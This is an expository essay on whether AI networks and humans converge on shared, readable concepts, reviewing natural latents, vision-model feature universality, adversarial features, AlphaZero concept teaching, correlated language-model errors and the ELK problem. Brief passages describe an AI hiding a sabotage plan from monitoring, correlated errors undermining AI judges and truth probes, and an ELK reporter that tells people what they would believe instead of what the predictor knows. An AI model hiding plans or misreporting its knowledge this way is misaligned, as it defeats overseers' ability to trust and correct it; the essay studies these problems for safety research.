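Wentworth and Lorell work through a version in which the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. They ask whether heads or tails form the majority in a batch of 1,000 tosses. A second batch usually has the same majority, so knowing one leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The majority does not determine the bias,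 because coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both usually produce a majority of heads. The majority nearly satisfies redundancy but not mediation, so it is not a natural latent.

### Where the guarantee fails

A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one must be computable from either observation alone, with the same result, and must account for all the statistical dependence between them. Approximate natural latents are more common. For example, separate regions of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and given that temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in another.

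Some of what safety researchers most want to know may fail the redundancy condition. For example, a plan to sabotage a task could explain the connection between a system's answers on Monday and its actions on Friday. But if the system hides the plan on Monday, its answers that day do not reveal it.

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents make exactly the same predictions about the two observations. This assumption fails when an AI system predicts something much better than people do.

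The guarantee also works in only one direction. If a human concept is a natural latent and the AI system's latent variable satisfies mediation, the concept is in principle a function of that variable. But the system's variable may contain much more, just as a record of 1,000 tosses contains more than the type of coin, and people may have no concepts for the rest. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function can be or provide a method for finding it.

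Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons for expecting real systems to use natural latents. A natural latent contains the least information that still explains how the observations are connected, so systems with limited capacity should tend to use it. It also contains all the information that every observation reveals on its own, which should make it useful to systems that must cope with missing or faulty inputs.

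The optimistic argument also requires human concepts to be natural latents, or close to them. One reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions, even though people have nearly identical cognitive architectures.

Research on monkeys gives some support to this objection. In *Visual Categorization*, Wang (2026) describes a learner who sees a flamingo in one group and a tuna in another. The rule could be "bird versus fish" or "flies versus swims", and only a new case, such as a penguin, shows which the learner has inferred. Monkeys generalise many rules as people do, including animate versus inanimate, but fail on culturally defined ones. They behave more like networks trained only on images than like humans. Some human concepts may therefore depend on human practices, which a network would have to learn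 from data that people produce.

### Features that recur across 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested whether people recognise the features that models share. They gave 162 vision models the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the output of each model's second-to-last layer.

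For each model, they calculated a table S of the similarities between all pairs of photographs. They then looked for a table W with 50 columns and no negative numbers such that

S ≈ W·Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly that dimension is present in each photograph. One dimension might have high values for photographs of animals and low values for everything else. The researchers could compare dimensions directly across models because all the dimensions describe the same photographs. They paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model. They then defined a dimension's universality as its average similarity to its partners, calibrated by shuffling the photographs.

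Universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54, so even the most universal dimensions did not recur perfectly. When the researchers repeated the procedure on the same model, the median agreement was 0.84.

People then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions. For each one, they looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values and decided whether these shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Raters chose neither for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared concept, with or without a shared visual appearance.

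A measure that does not depend on the raters gave a similar result. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds of object. In the least universal tenth, about 71% was between photographs of the same kind of object, which can differ in colour and viewpoint, for example.

Unstable dimensions could exaggerate this pattern, because they would fail to match other models and look meaningless to raters. Instability is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given the median agreement of 0.84, but the least stable dimensions could still have had some effect.

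A more serious concern is that the photographs and the method could both favour dimensions that people recognise. Each photograph shows an everyday object that people have a word for. Mahner and colleagues chose a decomposition without negative numbers partly because a similar one had described human similarity judgements well. They acknowledge that their models are mostly suited to tasks people find useful, and that their method cannot recover features stored in superposition.

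Universal dimensions were also no more important than the others to the models' similarity tables. When the researchers removed one dimension at a time, the loss of accuracy in reconstructing the similarity table S was almost unrelated to how universal the dimension was (correlation 0.01). Someone who understood only the universal dimensions would therefore miss much of how each model arranges the photographs.

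A model's average universality was not significantly correlated with its number of parameters (correlation 0.08) or its accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04). The study supports the claim that vision models share recognisable features, but gives no reason to expect larger models to share more of them.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single choice of architecture, training objective or data accounts for universality, but some of their comparisons were too small to rule out substantial effects. For example, among ten models of the same design, contrastive training produced more universal dimensions than other methods by a large margin, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

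In another comparison, of 23 networks with the same design and training pictures, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on geometry or simpler image properties. In a separate group of four models, the one trained only on faces had an average universality of 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for those trained on a variety of objects.

The study also used data from people who chose the odd one out of three pictures. Models with more universal dimensions predicted these choices better (correlation 0.76). The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, while guessing would give 33%. The difference is consistent but small. Further training to match human similarity judgements increased universality in eight of nine models, which suggests that making a model more human-like tends to make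 it more similar to other models.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on four language models. Most of its entries had no clear label, and they were hardly easier to interpret than the entries in separate dictionaries.

### Similarity between networks and brains

If networks and people learn the same structure, networks should resemble brains too. Mahner and colleagues also tested models against recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys, a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the recorded activity better (correlation 0.74). Chen and Bonner had reported in 2025 that networks and brains share a small number of dimensions. In a commentary, van Bree suggests that this overlap may reflect more than the statistics of the training data, because brains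 do not learn from collections such as ImageNet.

The universal representation hypothesis is the stronger claim that humans also have any features that networks share with one another. An event at CCN (2025), a computational neuroscience conference, also addressed whether features that networks do not share must be unlike anything in the brain.

People's brains also resemble one another, much as separately trained networks do. According to *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), a transformation that approximately preserves distances can translate one person's visual-cortex representations into another's. *Representations converge as brain maps diverge along the cortical hierarchy* (2026) reports that people have similar representations even though their brains are laid out differently. In 394 twins, the representations were less heritable than the layouts and depended on the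 environment people grew up in. This fits the idea that people's representations are similar partly because they experience the same world.

However, networks are still far from matching the brain completely. One of four gaps that Mineault (2026) describes in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* is that networks account for only about half the variance in the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a figure that has changed little in ten years. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that similarity to primate perception and neural activity levelled off, and in some cases fell, as vision models reached human accuracy or better. Mineault places the turning point at about 70% accuracy, and cites work by Gokce and Schrimpf in which similarity to human behaviour kept improving with more training data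 after similarity to neurons had levelled off.

The geometry gap concerns features that networks have and brains seem to lack. Researchers usually test whether a network's activations predict brain activity, but Muzellec and Kar also tested whether brain activity predicts the network's activations, and found this harder. Suppose a brain and a network both represent shape and colour, but the network also represents some fine texture. The network's activations could predict the brain's activity perfectly, but the brain's activity could not predict the texture feature. A network can therefore score highly on the usual test even if it has features the brain lacks. In York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), Muzellec said that supposedly brain-like models "rely on internal components that the brain does not appear to use".

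Networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to pictures were easier to predict from brain activity. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks may pick up many brittle features that do not help them generalise. This need not conflict with the finding that networks and brains share a small core of dimensions, because directions with little variation barely affect common similarity measures.

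Hundreds of networks predict the brain's neural responses about equally well, but they can differ in other ways. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes a test that revealed differences among leading networks. Researchers used the networks to design images that should make a monkey's neuron fire at each of 11 chosen rates.

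For language models, the effect of size on similarity to brains is also disputed. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used brain scans. Several found that larger models predicted brain activity better. But when one study controlled for the length of the models' activation lists, this advantage shrank or reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words were almost as similar to brains as models trained on billions.

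López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, though they acknowledge that size and performance do not fully explain the similarity. The disagreement over activation lists makes the support for a scaling trend weaker than their conclusion suggests. Raugel and colleagues found a consistent but small effect of size among vision models.

### From a brain-like representation to a readable one

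Even a perfect match with brain activity would not make a network's features understandable, because the brain activity may itself be uninterpreted. People can't directly observe what their own neurons represent. Most can recognise a friend's face immediately, for example, without being able to explain which details they used. To find out what a pattern of brain activity represents, neuroscientists have to compare it with known inputs or train a decoder on it, much as researchers do with a network.

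A network that predicts brain activity does not necessarily help explain how the brain works. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers an exchange between Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Wen Brunton on this question.

Similarity to human judgements is better evidence of readability than similarity to neural activity, because people can report their judgements and often discuss the reasons for them. But agreement on a judgement doesn't show that a person and a network use the same concept. Both might group a flamingo with an eagle and exclude a tuna, the person because the first two are birds and the network because they fly. Researchers would need a case such as the penguin, a bird that can't fly, to tell these concepts apart.

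Labelling every feature clearly would not make a model's computation simple. In the dictionary shared by four language models, 128 entries were active at a time, so 8,128 pairs could interact. The 50 dimensions in the vision study are easier to inspect, but they summarise which photographs a model treats as similar, not how it classifies them. The raters only labelled groups of photographs. To test whether people could follow the models, researchers would have to give participants an explanation based on these dimensions and ask them to predict a model's responses to new pictures.

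## Features that networks share and humans cannot read

A feature can recur across networks without being readable to people. For example, separately trained image classifiers share some patterns that people don't see. The study of 162 vision models found that people could name widely shared features more easily, but there are exceptions. There is less evidence about more abstract concepts. The chess program AlphaZero uses some ideas that surprised world champions, who seem to have learned some of them from examples. Language models also share many mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

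### Predictive patterns that people do not see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. The same altered photograph often fools other networks, even ones with a different design and different training pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the class. Many researchers had previously treated such examples as accidents of high-dimensional data or limited training sets.

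For a task with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as a function f that gives each picture x a number, scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the most damaging small change δ to every picture:

average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails this test is called non-robust. Training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor ears over a faint pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

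To find out whether such patterns are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that looked mislabelled.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and altered the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class.
3. They gave the altered picture the target class as its label. A person would see a dog labelled "cat".
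4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with target classes chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing because visible features lower the score in that test. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will classify real dogs as cats, so the network must have learned to recognise real dogs from something else. The random version is less conclusive, because Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information can leak into it.

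The same researchers also tested whether different networks learn the same patterns. They used one design, ResNet-50, to make a dataset whose labels look wrong to people, then trained five designs on it. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this dataset. Preetum Nakkiran separately constructed alterations that did not fool other networks, and found that training on the altered images did not produce a good classifier. Both results suggest that adversarial examples carry over between networks when the networks have learned some of the same predictive patterns.

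Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a network relies on features that humans cannot read, no explanation of the network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

### What remains of the 2019 result

Nakkiran's alterations also show that some adversarial examples do not use predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one network's weights. Such bugs aren't evidence of shared features, so researchers can't estimate how much networks share from the existence of adversarial examples alone.

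Researchers also disagree about whether people are really unable to understand the predictive patterns. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them correspond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A person might miss such a pattern in an altered picture but understand it immediately once someone described it, which would make it translatable in the previous section's sense.

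*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary image features. If they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues extracted the patterns from networks trained to assign class labels, so their results show only that the patterns are useful for that kind of task. Networks trained without labels might not learn them.

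These disputes don't overturn the central result that classifiers of different designs learn some of the same predictive patterns, which people do not notice. But the experiments compared designs rather than sizes, so they don't show whether larger networks share more of these patterns. They also don't contradict the study of 162 vision models, which used 50 dimensions to summarise the similarities between each model's representations of unaltered photographs. A faint pattern could affect a classification without changing such a summary much.

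Developers can make networks rely less on these patterns. Ilyas and colleagues made a second dataset whose only useful features were those used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on this dataset produced classifiers that were accurate and fairly resistant to such changes. These networks may be easier for people to understand, but that would be because someone built a human idea of similarity into the training, so it would not show that networks converge on readable features unaided.

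### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). This supports the idea that different learners discover the same concepts when they face the same problem. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also represent things that people don't know.

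Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts and tried to teach them. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations z⁺ along its preferred continuation with the activations z⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for a direction v that was consistently stronger in the first:

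minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small makes v depend on few neurons.

They then tested whether each candidate could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this earlier version on some of the positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter kept a concept only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games reconstructed v better than directions taken from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

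Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
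| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before studying and 47% afterwards. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample was small and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for strange moves. In the tests on networks, student networks trained on randomly chosen positions improved much less than those trained on a concept, but there was no such comparison for the grandmasters.

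The example the researchers describe in most detail looks more like an unfamiliar use of familiar ideas than an alien concept. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreats the bishop to the square the grandmaster had suggested. The pawn's advance weakens the enemy king, which lets AlphaZero sacrifice its queen several moves later for a long-term advantage. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces, but the grandmaster did not combine them here.

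Even so, the researchers could not state exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, without being given a label or definition. So people may be able to learn a concept well enough to use it before anyone can put it into words, which makes it harder to check that they have learned the right one.

The study also does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because its filters selected teachable ones. The 97.6% figure is not an estimate of the share that people could never learn, since many of the discarded candidates may have been known concepts or directions relevant to only one position. Every concept came from one program, so the study does not establish that other chess networks share them.

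A different chess network seems to represent some human concepts less clearly in its later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre, on a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The probes' accuracy fell from as much as 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% in a late one. The researchers interpret this as a drift toward "alien representations", but the network may discard a concept after using it to evaluate a move. The probes tested only for human concepts, so the results do not show what the later layers represent instead.

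### Whether better language models make the same mistakes

Two networks can converge on a wrong representation, and that convergence would also be included in a similarity score. Researchers can also use mistakes to compare models whose activations outsiders cannot record. Accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers look at the questions the models get wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. For the 349 models on the other leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs from the same company or with the same base design agreed more. More accurate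 pairs also agreed more after the researchers controlled for these factors.

Shared origins may explain more of the similarity between models than is publicly known. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure corrects for accuracy:

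κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions. If they were independent and spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options, they would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.75 would therefore give κ ≈ 0.28.

Wrong options are not equally attractive. If one tempts anyone who half-knows the subject, two models can both choose it without having similar representations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the expected agreement on each question from how often pairs of other models, when wrong, choose the same answer. Without this correction, agreement may rise with capability because better models make errors mainly on questions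 with a very tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two good models would both be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, probably in part because some wrong options were tempting. The result still matters in practice, because a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

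Forecasting questions have no multiple-choice options, but they have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because when an event with a 10% chance happens, all good forecasters will have given it a low probability and their errors will be in the same direction.

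Results for models that judge other models' answers suggest that capability matters as well as origin. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested judges on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is marked as better. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. The average over all pairs of the six leading judges was 0.44, which makes their combined vote worth about as much as

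6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9

independent judges. The study does not identify the cause. Wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because strong judges would agree with one another against a wrong label more consistently than weak ones would.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, provides some counter-evidence. If models lacked the same pieces of knowledge, they should tend to answer questions that need the same piece either all correctly or all incorrectly. Across 24 models, the largest pattern of this kind, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, which depended mainly on one small Llama model. Correcting for letter preferences left only a marginal pattern. However, Ali tested whether models miss questions in groups, not whether two models choose the same wrong answer.

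### Shared errors in the activations

All these studies examine outputs, but two models can reach the same wrong answer through different internal processes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore compares models' outputs with the predictions of probes trained to detect from the activations whether a claim is true. It covers five datasets and 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters.

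They measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. When the outputs were adjusted to accept claims as often as the probes did, the terms averaged 9.3% and 4.0% for the outputs, and 5.4% and 3.7% for one type of probe. Reading the activations therefore reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 against 0.25).

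Training both probes on the same examples may account for some of this correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues trained them on separate examples, the correlation hardly changed for the first type of probe and fell by 0.043 for a second type. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with the first type, but reduced false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A safety team should therefore not treat agreement between truth probes on two models as two independent confirmations.

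However, the shared errors can be partly detected. Among the claims that both models accepted, a score based on the second type of probe ranked a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score worked because each model's own activations contained signs of error, and combining activations from both models added little. When the researchers tested methods for detecting shared errors on new kinds of data, the figure fell to between 64% and 66%.

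Shared errors weaken the optimistic argument's inference that what networks agree on is true. A feature labelled "true" in two models may partly track what both models represent as plausible. Shared errors do not themselves show that networks have features people can't read, since people often hold the same misconceptions.

### When a human concept has no counterpart

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines the possibility that a network predicts the world better than people do but uses different concepts. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor network forecasts what a camera will show after each possible action, and a reporter answers questions about the predictor's knowledge, such as whether the diamond is still there. If the system replaced the diamond with a fake, the camera would still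 appear to show a diamond, but the predictor would have had to represent the substitution to forecast the picture.

The researchers want training to produce a direct translator, a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, for example, the reporter can find the diamond by checking every position. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. People can answer reliably only in cases they understand, where the two reporters give the same answers.

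The predictor may also have no single variable for a diamond. It might represent only atoms, or predict social trends without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches that people would not recognise as abstractions. As the predictor grows, translation may become more complicated while simulating a person does not, so a training method that favours simple reporters could select the simulator. Convergence would not expose this failure, because human simulators attached to two different networks would imitate the same mistaken person and give the same answers.

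Christiano and colleagues present this as a worst case that a safe method should be able to handle, and accept that language models may think mostly in human concepts. The LessWrong post *core assumptions of elk* argues that the problem already assumes some overlap with human concepts, because the predictor must have something that corresponds to the human concept of the diamond in order to know about it and find that knowledge useful. According to the post, this overlap is the main starting point for solving the problem, and without it there might be no natural difference between translating and simulating.

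### What it would cost to learn unfamiliar concepts

People can learn new concepts, as the grandmasters seem to have done, and can often define them in familiar terms. For example, chess players know every term in "provoke a pawn move that makes a later queen sacrifice work". Christiano and colleagues consider an ambitious version of this idea, in which AI assistants help people do science until they understand whatever the predictor has learned.

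Their objection is that "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Training keeps any change that improves prediction, whereas people have to understand each change to their theories. Building a model that explains why a protein folds in a certain way could take far more computation than building one that only predicts the fold. People who insisted on understanding everything might therefore fall behind developers who did not, even if all the assistants were honest.

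People could inspect the finished network, so they would not have to rediscover every concept. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the right correspondence might be obvious once found, but they want a procedure for recognising it in any network. Without one, a wrong correspondence might look equally convincing.

The number of concepts is also a difficulty. If it took one person an hour to learn and check a concept, a million concepts would take about 500 years of full-time work. Difficult concepts may take longer. In the chess study, some of the world's best players studied only three or four concepts each and still missed more than half of the later puzzles. AI systems could write the definitions much faster, but people would then have to trust definitions they had not checked.

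A safety team may not need to translate every concept in a network. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to straightforward questions with clear answers, such as whether a diamond is in a room. Answering such a question requires translating only the variables relevant to it, though finding them may mean searching the whole network. Convergence could reduce the work further, except for concepts that first appear in a new, more capable network.
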